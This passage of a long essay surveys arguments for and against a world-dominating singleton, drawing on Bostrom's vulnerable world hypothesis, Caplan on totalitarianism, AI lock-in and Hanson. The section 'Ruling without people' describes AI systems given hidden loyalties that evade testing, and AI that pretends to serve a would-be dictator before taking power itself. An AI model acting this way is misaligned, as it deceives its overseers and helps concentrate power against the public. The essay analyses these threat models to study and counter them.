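To escape, the competitors need someone above them to change the rules. A government, for example, can make filters compulsory. But governments compete too, and Alexander doubts that a well-run country could isolate itself, because it would still be exposed to foreign armies, foreign economic competition and dangerous technologies it had declined to build. He concludes that only a power above all the competitors can end the traps permanently. He proposes a superintelligent AI that shares human values, which he calls a Gardener.

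The fish farm example doesn't fully support this conclusion, because an ordinary court could enforce a contract among the farmers without a ruler of the world. Only traps between the highest powers have no court above them, so the case for a singleton depends on how many of those traps there are and how much harm they do.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom argues in his vulnerable world hypothesis that a new technology could do enormous harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and that we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it.

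Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Making a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states now have them. Bostrom asks us to imagine that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass or kept the method secret, since any good physics student might have rediscovered it. Some people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for revenge, for ransom, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them today.

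Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless we leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have the usual wide range of human motives. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

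He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
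| 2b | Very many people have reason to do a little damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than ours | Global governance, with regulation inside each country |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment |

A singleton would help least with Type 0 dangers. It could wait and study the matter, but a wrong conclusion would still destroy it.

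### Why policing, and why worldwide

Bostrom considers other remedies and finds them inadequate. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would allow more time to prepare, but that wouldn't help if no one ever developed a good defence.

Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would also achieve surprisingly little. We don't know whether a future weapon would need one such person or thousands to cause devastation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 (an invented range), which covers four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing destroyers is a shift of only 0.3 powers of ten, so it would prevent devastation in only about 7.5 percent of cases. Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 percent.

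The remaining option is to stop people before they act. In the extreme version, which Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if someone appears to be building a weapon, and the officer can send a drone or the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

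National policing would not be enough if one state could opt out. Suppose a single release of an engineered virus could kill billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else however well it was run. Somebody would need the power to overrule it. The need for such a power is even more direct in Type 2a, where the states themselves are the danger and better domestic surveillance might only make them more formidable enemies.

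Bostrom requires this authority only to reliably settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilization. In theory, he adds, one superpower could satisfy the hypothesis by becoming dominant enough to impose a solution in a sufficiently dire emergency. An authority that could overrule every state on questions of survival would nearly be a singleton, even if it had no role in ordinary taxation.

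Bostrom also argues that if we wait until the danger is obvious, it may be too late to prevent it. A surveillance system takes years to build and international agreements can take decades, but within a week a blogger might explain how to misuse a published laboratory result. One option is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk that somebody uses the system to impose totalitarian rule.

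### Objections to the vulnerable world argument

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

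This is good evidence against the claim that things are steadily getting worse. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a single black ball would be enough and might break every earlier trend. But Hanson also points out that it is hard to assign a probability to a danger that need not appear in any trend. People can invent extreme but unlikely scenarios in favour of less governance as well as more, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new disadvantages of governance as well as new advantages.

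Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object to this remedy because an authoritarian state could take over such a surveillance system. They also ask who gets to decide that this risk is worth taking, since some people would welcome the system and others would be appalled by it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, suspect that "humanity" would not decide. They fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name, within the existing hierarchy of states.

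Bostrom's paper anticipates some of this. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might end political progress, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests designing the system so that it can operate only if several independent parties consent. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a cruder one started in a panic. These replies are reasonable, but they don't answer Cremer and Kemp's question about who decides. Because Bostrom's argument sets aside most of the drawbacks, it can't show that we should build such a system, and he doesn't claim that it does.

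Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so surveillance could create some of the people it was meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, so we don't know how large the effect is. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits its importance: if halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the risk only slightly, doubling it should increase the risk only slightly. Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies in advance, so that we can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. A good map would make the case for watching everybody much weaker, but it would also help anyone who wanted a black ball.

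### What a friendly superintelligence could add

The arguments so far have been about how a singleton could prevent disasters. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also sees a large potential benefit. He thinks a future with a superintelligence that does what we would ideally want would be orders of magnitude better than one in which humans never built superintelligence.

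His main reason is that intelligence solves problems of every kind. A human can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, whereas a machine might attend to millions of complex thoughts and how they relate. Working out what a good future looks like is also a hard problem, and we might never solve it without more intelligence. He doesn't think the machine would have to run our lives, since it might set up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to us.

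Soares's other reason is defence. He expects that humans without superintelligence would eventually meet aliens, or an AI built by aliens, and be overpowered. He puts the chance at about 80 percent, but stresses that this figure is off the cuff. The estimate depends on a series of guesses about how common aliens are and what they build, and people who reject those guesses can still accept his point about intelligence.

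Soares thinks unaided humans would probably do fine if nobody destroyed them and if dissatisfied groups could always leave and try new ways of living. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance of civilization getting stuck in a bad state. This should worry anyone who wants a singleton that isn't a friendly superintelligence, since the singleton could stop people from leaving. Soares also expects that by default we would fail to make a superintelligence friendly, and would get a future with almost nothing of value in it.

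### Bostrom's 2025 proposal

Bostrom's recent work on who should control advanced AI describes an arrangement much less sweeping than a world government. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) outlines a model in which one or more companies, working under a government's rules, develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. People all over the world could buy shares, and the arrangement would reduce the risk of a government seizing the company. Corporate governance would be stricter than now, and Bostrom would add international agreements as far as they are desirable and feasible.

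Bostrom says the status quo imperfectly approximates this model. He compares it with proposals modelled on the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN, and Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. He calls his model very imperfect, but argues that it is more inclusive, more practical and better at giving people reasons to cooperate, especially if AGI arrives soon. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, one advantage is that it relies on long-tested property rights rather than newly designed institutions.

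The proposal offers another way to address his earlier worry about inequality. In 2005 he suggested that a singleton created in advance could share the gains from a decisive breakthrough. Under open investment, shareholders in many countries would already own part of whichever company made the breakthrough. That would help only people who could afford shares, and only if the company and its government continued to honour those shares once they had the power to refuse.

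Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* comes closer to the older idea. It recommends an international project, modelled largely on Intelsat, that would have a monopoly on developing AGI and limits that would stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom's model allows one company but doesn't require a monopoly.

Bostrom's 2025 proposal doesn't withdraw his claim that only a singleton could save eudaemonic agents if competition threatened to eliminate them. The proposal concerns how to organize the development of AGI, while his earlier argument was about what could restrain competition in the very long run, and he always treated which policies to promote now as a separate question. His practical emphasis has moved towards existing companies, governments and property rights, though he says he doesn't hold the proposal with great conviction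 and put it forward so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

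## Why a singleton is feared

A power that could tax mindless outsourcing everywhere could also tax friendship, and nobody could stop it. People who fear singletons often accept that one could end arms races or limit competition. But they doubt we can count on getting a good one, and worry that a bad one might last forever.

### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom puts the danger of a singleton going bad first among its disadvantages. States can go bad too, but if a singleton does, a whole civilization goes bad with it.

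Suppose any government has a 20 percent chance of turning permanently bad. A singleton would then have a 20 percent chance of ruining everything. If ten governments of equal size ruled instead, and each went bad independently, the chance of all ten going bad would be about one in ten million. On average, they would still ruin a fifth of the world, which is also the average damage from a singleton. Dividing the world is therefore much safer for someone who mainly wants some good societies to survive, but no better for someone who simply adds up how well everyone's life goes.

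Separate states can also limit one another's failures, which reduces the expected damage. Bostrom notes that rivals may overtake or invade a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and that its people may emigrate. He adds that inventions made elsewhere may eventually reach it, and that more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, and its people would have nowhere to go and no better society to copy.

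An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects that people could not escape a world government by moving elsewhere. It adds that world government would worsen voter ignorance. This seems plausible, since someone with one vote among billions has even less reason to study the issues than someone with one vote among millions.

Bostrom's partial reply is that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside its borders. Provinces could try different laws, people could move between them, and everyone could see which ones were failing. This would help a well-meaning singleton notice its mistakes, but it would do little against a malicious one, because the provinces would keep their independence only as long as the central power allowed it.

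Even a good singleton might have drawbacks, such as added layers of bureaucracy. Bostrom thinks that whether the benefits would outweigh them depends on the singleton's structure and technology, and on how serious the world's coordination problems are. Creating a singleton by force could do far more harm. If one nation seems close to permanent supremacy, the others have an unusually strong reason to fight, because they may never get another chance. They might attack even if they had misjudged that nation's intentions.

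### How totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a really bad government could last. Governments like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which tried to remake human nature by terror, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none of the main ones lasted very long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or whether we were lucky. He admits that there is little evidence to go on, since even the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case.

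Caplan thinks we were mostly lucky that past totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies removed Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home and whose generals wanted a less aggressive policy than he did. If he had been more cautious abroad, he would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan therefore argues that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had become unworkable, as is popularly believed.

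Succession was the weak point. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Later Soviet leaders stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes without bringing back mass murder. As they aged, they had more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and moved the country towards a market economy. Caplan thinks more ruthless colleagues could have prevented both reforms by considering only hard-liners for the Soviet leadership and by killing Deng.

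New leaders often turned out to be moderates because they could see that people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to know this. A regime can cut its people off from the rest of the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. Eventually its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, in which a regime must either expose its future leaders to demoralizing comparisons or grow dangerously weak.

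A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan suggests that stagnation would even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens us".

Technology could solve the succession problem more directly. Caplan expects little from better surveillance, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about anything that would expose secret doubters inside the ruling party, such as brain scans or genetic tests for independent-mindedness. Drugs might make people docile, and life extension might keep one leader in office indefinitely. Small improvements in choosing successors would matter a great deal. If a regime changed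 leaders every twenty years and each change had a 10 percent chance of bringing in a reformer, it would have about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Screening that cut the risk at each change to 0.1 percent would raise that chance to about 95 percent.

Past technology may have worked against tyranny. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organize resistance. Caplan accepts that future effects are hard to predict, but he still expects technology to eventually provide what a stable tyranny would need.

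He gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork.

Caplan's 25 percent figure could include tyrannies that unified the world by conquest as well as world governments that became totalitarian later, since both would leave the world with one country. It is therefore easy to misread as the chance that a peaceful world republic would turn totalitarian. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, so he must mostly be thinking of democracies that decay into tyranny. Anyone who thinks conquest is more likely has less reason to use his figure against a republic that countries join freely.

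In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect us from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that no free countries would then be left to act as a safety valve. Bostrom had also suggested that a nation with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it to itself for long enough to subjugate the rest, which Caplan found highly implausible.

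Having several powers would not be enough to prevent lasting totalitarianism. Caplan points to George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight perpetual wars. People are miserable in all three, so no state makes the others look bad. He thinks such a world could also be quite stable, although a territory that seceded and became freer would threaten it. His argument supports having free countries somewhere more than it supports having many countries.

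80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that such a regime would be hard to achieve, because it would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. The careers organization ranks work on the problem below its top priorities.

Caplan thinks movements that see a grave danger and demand great sacrifices are the kind that become totalitarian, so exaggerated fears of doom could lead people to create a worse danger. This is a problem for anyone who wants a singleton in order to prevent catastrophes. A post on LessWrong argues that a single world government would help with most of the large risks to humanity, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be one. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, replies to the libertarians in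 the field that anarchy has risks as well. He is right, but Caplan does not deny this, and says a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. The two disagree mostly about how often humanity is in that position.

### Values that might last for a trillion years

Caplan's tyranny still depends on people, who grow old and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider institutions run by AI systems instead. Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions has become practically impossible to change. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. This is a claim about feasibility, not a prediction that someone will do it.

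Such an institution would need a record of its values that never decayed. Digital storage makes this easy. Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no entry has a 1 percent chance of flipping in any year, and once a year a machine compares all the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. With 21 copies, an entry has roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance of going wrong over a trillion years. With 51 copies, a record of a thousand trillion entries has about a 1 in 50 billion chance of any mistake over the same period. These figures are invented, and they assume that the copies fail independently. A saboteur who altered all the copies at once, or a fault in the software that compares them, would defeat the scheme.

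But a perfect record is useless if people read it differently over time, as judges do with old constitutions. The founders could therefore also store a mind, such as an AI system that understood their values in depth or an upload of one of the founders. Whenever a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of this mind and ask for its judgment. The copy would not have lived through the centuries that might have changed its opinions.

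AI systems could also do the enforcing, as police, soldiers and officials. They need not age or retire, so the institution would avoid the succession problem that Caplan describes. It could regularly compare each system with the stored original and replace any that had drifted.

Finally, the institution would have to survive. It could keep copies in many distant places to protect itself from natural disasters. It would need overwhelming power to protect itself from enemies, and this requirement makes lock-in depend on something like a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to found the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

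The argument depends most on someone being able to build AI systems that reliably hold the chosen values, even in situations nobody foresaw. If the stored mind misunderstood its founders, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding. The argument also assumes that no stronger aliens turn up, and that those in charge want permanence and leave themselves no way to repeal the arrangement. They might well leave one, but a single group of founders who didn't would be enough to make the arrangement permanent.

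Before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* named lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's argument that this century could shape the very long run. It described the blog's earlier case for societies that remain stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy" and said the case lacked an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing technical analysis, but it does much less to establish how likely anyone is to gain the power needed for lock-in.

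### Ruling without people

Every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people. A dictator cannot fire every gun or run every ministry himself, so he depends on soldiers who can refuse to shoot and workers who can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because one person could replace them all with machines that obeyed only him. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do physical work.

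The machines might be openly loyal to a leader. During a crisis, an army might hurriedly buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order. The leader would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening.

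Machines could also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Years later an army might test its new robots thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the company's systems were better at hiding the loyalty than the army's experts were at finding it.

Or a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack into military robots or to design new weapons without human staff who might expose the plan. Forethought thinks these dangers reinforce one another, since someone with exclusive access to advanced AI would also find it easier to insert secret loyalties.

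After the coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies, so he would not need to keep anyone happy. If his country had a big enough lead in AI, he might effectively take control of the rest of the world. He could also use AI systems to preserve his goals indefinitely, as *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

Forethought and Caplan disagree about whether anyone could get so far ahead. Caplan thought modern communications would spread a breakthrough too quickly. Forethought argues that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months would become an enormous difference in capability. If this is right, it is little comfort that rivals would eventually learn the secret. If research speeds up only modestly, Caplan's argument is still good, and a coup would be more likely to produce a national dictatorship with powerful neighbours.

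Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. It recommends that developers check their systems for hidden loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. This advice partly conflicts with Forethought's proposal for an international project with a monopoly on AGI, although that proposal includes limits on the leading country.

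More recent work treats a coup as only one route to extreme power. *PowerBench* (2026) summarizes Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration as the acquisition of power, the disempowerment of others, and entrenchment. This could happen while courts and elections continued, as a small elite gradually stopped needing voters, taxpayers or workers. *PowerBench* also cites work by MacAskill and Assadi on how a distribution of power becomes permanent, because those who hold political power shape the institutions that preserve it.

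*PowerBench* tests how much language models help users who are trying to shift power, and whether this depends on who asks, what language they use, and who would be affected. It could show whether a model would willingly help someone take power, but it does not measure what would happen afterwards, and its designers do not claim that it does.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself catastrophic. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. Forethought explains well why strikes and disobedience would lose their force once machines do the work. Its explanation of why foreign opposition would fail depends on one country having a very large lead.

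### Tyranny, mistaken goals and honest error

People who warn against a bad singleton may have very different dangers in mind. One is a tyrant, a person or group who puts their own wishes above everyone else's. Life under a tyrant could be horrible, and Caplan suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction. But most tyrants are human and want an audience, and perhaps company, so some eudaemonic agents might survive under them. A tyrant may also relent. Constitutional limits and measures against coups are mainly meant to prevent tyranny.

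A superintelligent AI with mistaken goals might use the matter we depend on for some purpose that nobody chose, even if it neither hated anyone nor wanted subjects. Dividing power among its human operators would not help much, because it would obey none of them. Forethought also warns that a would-be dictator might seize power in a coup using AI systems that only pretended to share his aims, then lose it to them.

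A well-meant singleton could also make a moral mistake permanent. Suppose that in 1750 a group of sincere statesmen had founded a singleton on the moral views then common among powerful Europeans, and had designed it never to change. It might have kept the peace ever since, but also kept slavery legal. Nobody involved would have needed to be cruel by the standards of their time. People who share a mistake will not recognize it, so the founders would have had no reason to use the safeguards they had set up.

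Bostrom's remedy for bad evolution, a singleton that subsidizes conscious beings, could fail if the singleton relied on a false theory of which beings are conscious. It might then spend a billion years filling the galaxy with machines that passed its test for consciousness but felt nothing, while its measurements continued to indicate success.

Internal diversity protects better against sincere rulers' mistakes than against tyranny, because sincere rulers might listen to dissenters. The same is true of a rule that leaves the founding values open to revision. But a tyrant could take control of any procedure for revising them, so the founders would have to decide whether they feared that more than being wrong about their own values.

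### Could a safe singleton still control evolution?

Many supporters of a singleton would reply that it need not do much. Bostrom imagines an almost undetectable superintelligence that would guarantee security and do little else. Such a singleton would have fewer moral views to get wrong.

A singleton with only a few rules to enforce would still have the power to do far more, because the means of detecting and stopping a dangerous weapons project anywhere would also let it control everyone's lives in detail. People would be relying on something to keep it to those few rules.

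In an ordinary state, courts, voters and the threat of revolt help to restrain those in power. Constitutional limits could work inside a singleton too, if its highest decisions required several separate bodies to agree. The bodies would together form one agency, much as two people with different keys to a safe can open it only together. They might still collude over the centuries, and no outsider could intervene if they did. The founders could instead build the limits into the AI systems that handle enforcement. But that requires the technology of lock-in, so it would work only if the founders could reliably give AI systems the values they intended. Any mistake in the rules might also be permanent.

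It is harder to say whether such a singleton could change the fitness function for everyone, as Bostrom wanted a singleton to do. That depends on which rules it is allowed to enforce.

A singleton that prevented only violence and theft would stop fitness-maximizers from seizing what eudaemonic agents own, but not from growing faster. In the earlier example, where fitness-maximizers' holdings grow at 3 percent a year and eudaemonic agents' holdings at 2 percent, the eudaemonic share would still shrink towards zero as long as there were new resources to acquire.

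A few general rules could do more without anyone having to judge whose life was worthwhile. Suppose that half the founding families are eudaemonic and half are fitness-maximizers. The singleton collects a levy of 1 percent a year on everybody's wealth and divides the proceeds equally among the founding families, however many descendants or copies each one has. The eudaemonic families' share of wealth would settle at about 29 percent, because a family that grew richer would pay in more while its equal payment added less relative to its wealth. A levy of about 0.5 percent would hold the share at roughly 20 percent. Among uploads whose wealth grew a hundred times faster, the levy would have to be a hundred times higher, which would make the singleton hard to overlook.

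These rules would protect families but not their ways of life. A family of musicians could gradually turn into fitness-maximizers and still collect its share. To prevent this, the singleton would have to reward love, play or consciousness directly, as Bostrom's proposed subsidies would. It would then have to inspect minds, decide which of their activities had value, and guard against agents that selection had made good at passing the inspection. A limited singleton could probably keep slow-growing families from losing almost everything, but to ensure that some of their members still enjoyed life, it would need some of the powers its limits were meant to exclude.

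## The view that competition's winners may be good enough

Someone who finds a singleton too dangerous could let competition run and accept whatever ways of life it favours. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to this view. He agrees with Bostrom about many of the effects of unrestrained competition, including the return to subsistence incomes. But he doesn't think the result would be a disaster, and he fears what a world government might do.

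### Poor but happy descendants

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence. If income doubled once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^70, about the number of atoms in our galaxy, in roughly 23,000 years, and by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. Income growth must therefore slow, while groups like the Hutterites and the Mormons keep multiplying. Unless strong central controls prevent it, incomes will then fall back much as Bostrom describes, but Hanson still expects these descendants to be "basically happy".

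Hanson calls our period the dreamtime, a word he borrows from Aboriginal accounts of creation. Wealth protects us from our mistakes, so we can live long, happy lives while holding false beliefs and values that don't help us reproduce. Hanson thinks our descendants will find it odd that we had so few children and spent so much on medicine that didn't make us healthier. He expects them to have more in common with our hunting ancestors, who also lived near subsistence in a slow, fragmented world and mostly behaved in ways that suited it. He imagines them writing tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long ages of adaptive behavior ahead, were horrified, and failed to prevent them.

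This makes the tastes Bostrom wants to protect look like habits of an unusual period. Hanson thinks humans evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals when times are good, because allies and reputation are among the few investments that last until times are bad. But the origin of a taste doesn't determine its worth. Music could still be one of the best things in life even if people first made it to win allies.

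In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes settlers at the edge of a wave of space colonization who spend almost nothing on luxuries. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals or most subsistence-level humans in history. He thinks they can still find "value, nobility, and happiness", because a tough life is normal to them. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of copied uploads on subsistence wages. Subsistence might be much less unpleasant for an upload than for a peasant, since a comfortable virtual world without hunger or disease could be cheap to provide. Assadi notes that writers on the future disagree about how good life in such an economy would be, and cites replies to the book from Caplan and Alexander.

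Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view some others have of living on very little. This is good evidence that poverty makes life worse, but weaker evidence against Hanson, because someone can be very dissatisfied with their living standards and still be glad to be alive.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what kinds of minds these descendants would have, as Hanson himself says. He allows that a mind on the frontier might be broken into millions of parts that interact with trillions of others. This sounds a lot like Bostrom's network of mental modules, which might feel nothing. Even if our ancestors were happy near subsistence, they had human brains, so their example is weak evidence about minds this different.

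Much also depends on how happy "basically happy" is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the same resources could support either 100 comfortable lives, each with a wellbeing of 10, or 1,000 lives at subsistence. Someone who simply adds up wellbeing should prefer the crowded world if each of its lives scores above 1, and the comfortable world if each scores below 1. If subsistence lives scored even slightly below zero, every additional one would make things worse. People who care about the quality of lives as well as their number might reject the crowded world even if its total wellbeing were higher.

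### Descendants who disagree with us

Hanson also denies that a change in values is a catastrophe. In *AI is Acceleration*, he points out that descendants have always changed their priorities and norms, even when their ancestors disapproved, and that ancestors typically made great sacrifices for them anyway. He expects AI systems likewise to develop different priorities, and to win their conflicts with humans. He says ancestors would need unprecedented powers over their descendants to stop this.

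He means "descendants" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he treats the word as a technical term in the general theory of selection, which doesn't require DNA. He says human evolution has long been mostly cultural, so an AI that inherits many of our features is as much a descendant as a grandchild is.

Hanson has defended this view in recent disputes over AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Hanson replied the same day with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). In his paraphrase, they argue that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that selection or training produced it. Hanson went on to publish the posts "Don't Other AIs" in September 2026 and "Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality" that October.

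His argument is a good one against anyone who thinks all moral change is loss. A slaveholder in 1750 would have hated much of what his descendants believed, and he would have been wrong. But those descendants still had human brains, and could still love their children and enjoy a joke. Losing the capacity to enjoy anything would be a very different change from losing a religion. Being a descendant in Darwin's sense guarantees very little, because a mindless accounting module copied from a human brain would also be a descendant in that sense.

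Hanson has become more worried about how a return to competition would happen. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), he looks back at his essay after fifteen years and says he had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be to raise selection pressures again. He now writes mainly about cultural drift, in which norms keep changing with too little variety and selection to weed out the harmful changes. The Trajectory, a podcast that interviewed him, summarizes his warning as being that the current world order will likely collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive successor. In October 2026 Hanson wrote that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". So he may think competition's eventual winners will be good enough, but he doesn't seem to think the transition to them will be.

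### A government that nobody can replace

In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson asks whether a world government would decay because it had no competition. He accepts the usual benefits, such as preventing wars, widening trade and paying for global public goods. He adds decay to the familiar drawbacks he lists, such as more internal conflict and a single point of failure for the whole planet.

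Large software systems can rot as programmers add features and adapt them to new hardware, because each change creates new links between parts that used to be separate. Every later change then becomes harder, until the owners throw the system away and write a new one. Legal systems also become more tangled, though a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Individual organisms decay, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Whole biospheres and industries with many diverse firms, by contrast, tend to keep innovating. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to, and asks whether keeping it very simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

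The analogies vary in strength. Hanson cites research suggesting that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, and a firm that has stopped growing may still be doing its job well. Many empires fell to rivals, which a world government wouldn't have. A paper he added in 2023, on premodern states becoming more fragile with age, is more relevant, but those states also had rival neighbours. Rot might reassure people who fear a permanent tyranny, since a decaying government may eventually collapse. The worst case would be a government that could still suppress every rival long after it had lost its other abilities.

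Lock-in technology would not obviously fix this. Error-correcting storage can protect a constitution from copying mistakes, but software becomes unmanageable mostly because people keep changing it, and copying a tangled system perfectly does not make it less tangled. A government that never changed anything would avoid this problem but would have trouble with new circumstances.

Hanson fears a competent world government as well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose a measurable goal and betting markets help decide which policies would best achieve it. He thinks that if it worked, governments could manage more of life on a larger scale, perhaps the whole world. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines such a world government whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals while its culture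 drifted and its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. He had also worried that a world government might ban the colonization of space.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may be a big reason why the past had so much competition, and therefore so much cultural evolution. Stronger government would make some places decline faster and help others adapt much better. He thinks this greater variation would be good in the long run, though the transition might be painful. But that depends on having several separately governed places, so that the successful ones can outlast the failures, and under a single world government there would be only one.

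Hanson doesn't oppose every world government. He says he can't think of a more promising solution to cultural drift than futarchy, and that a large futarchy with the right long-term goal might get us to the stars. Bostrom could agree that everything depends on the goal, but they would probably choose different ones. Hanson wants government to keep civilization adaptive, while Bostrom wants it to protect what adaptation might eliminate.

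### What past progress can tell us

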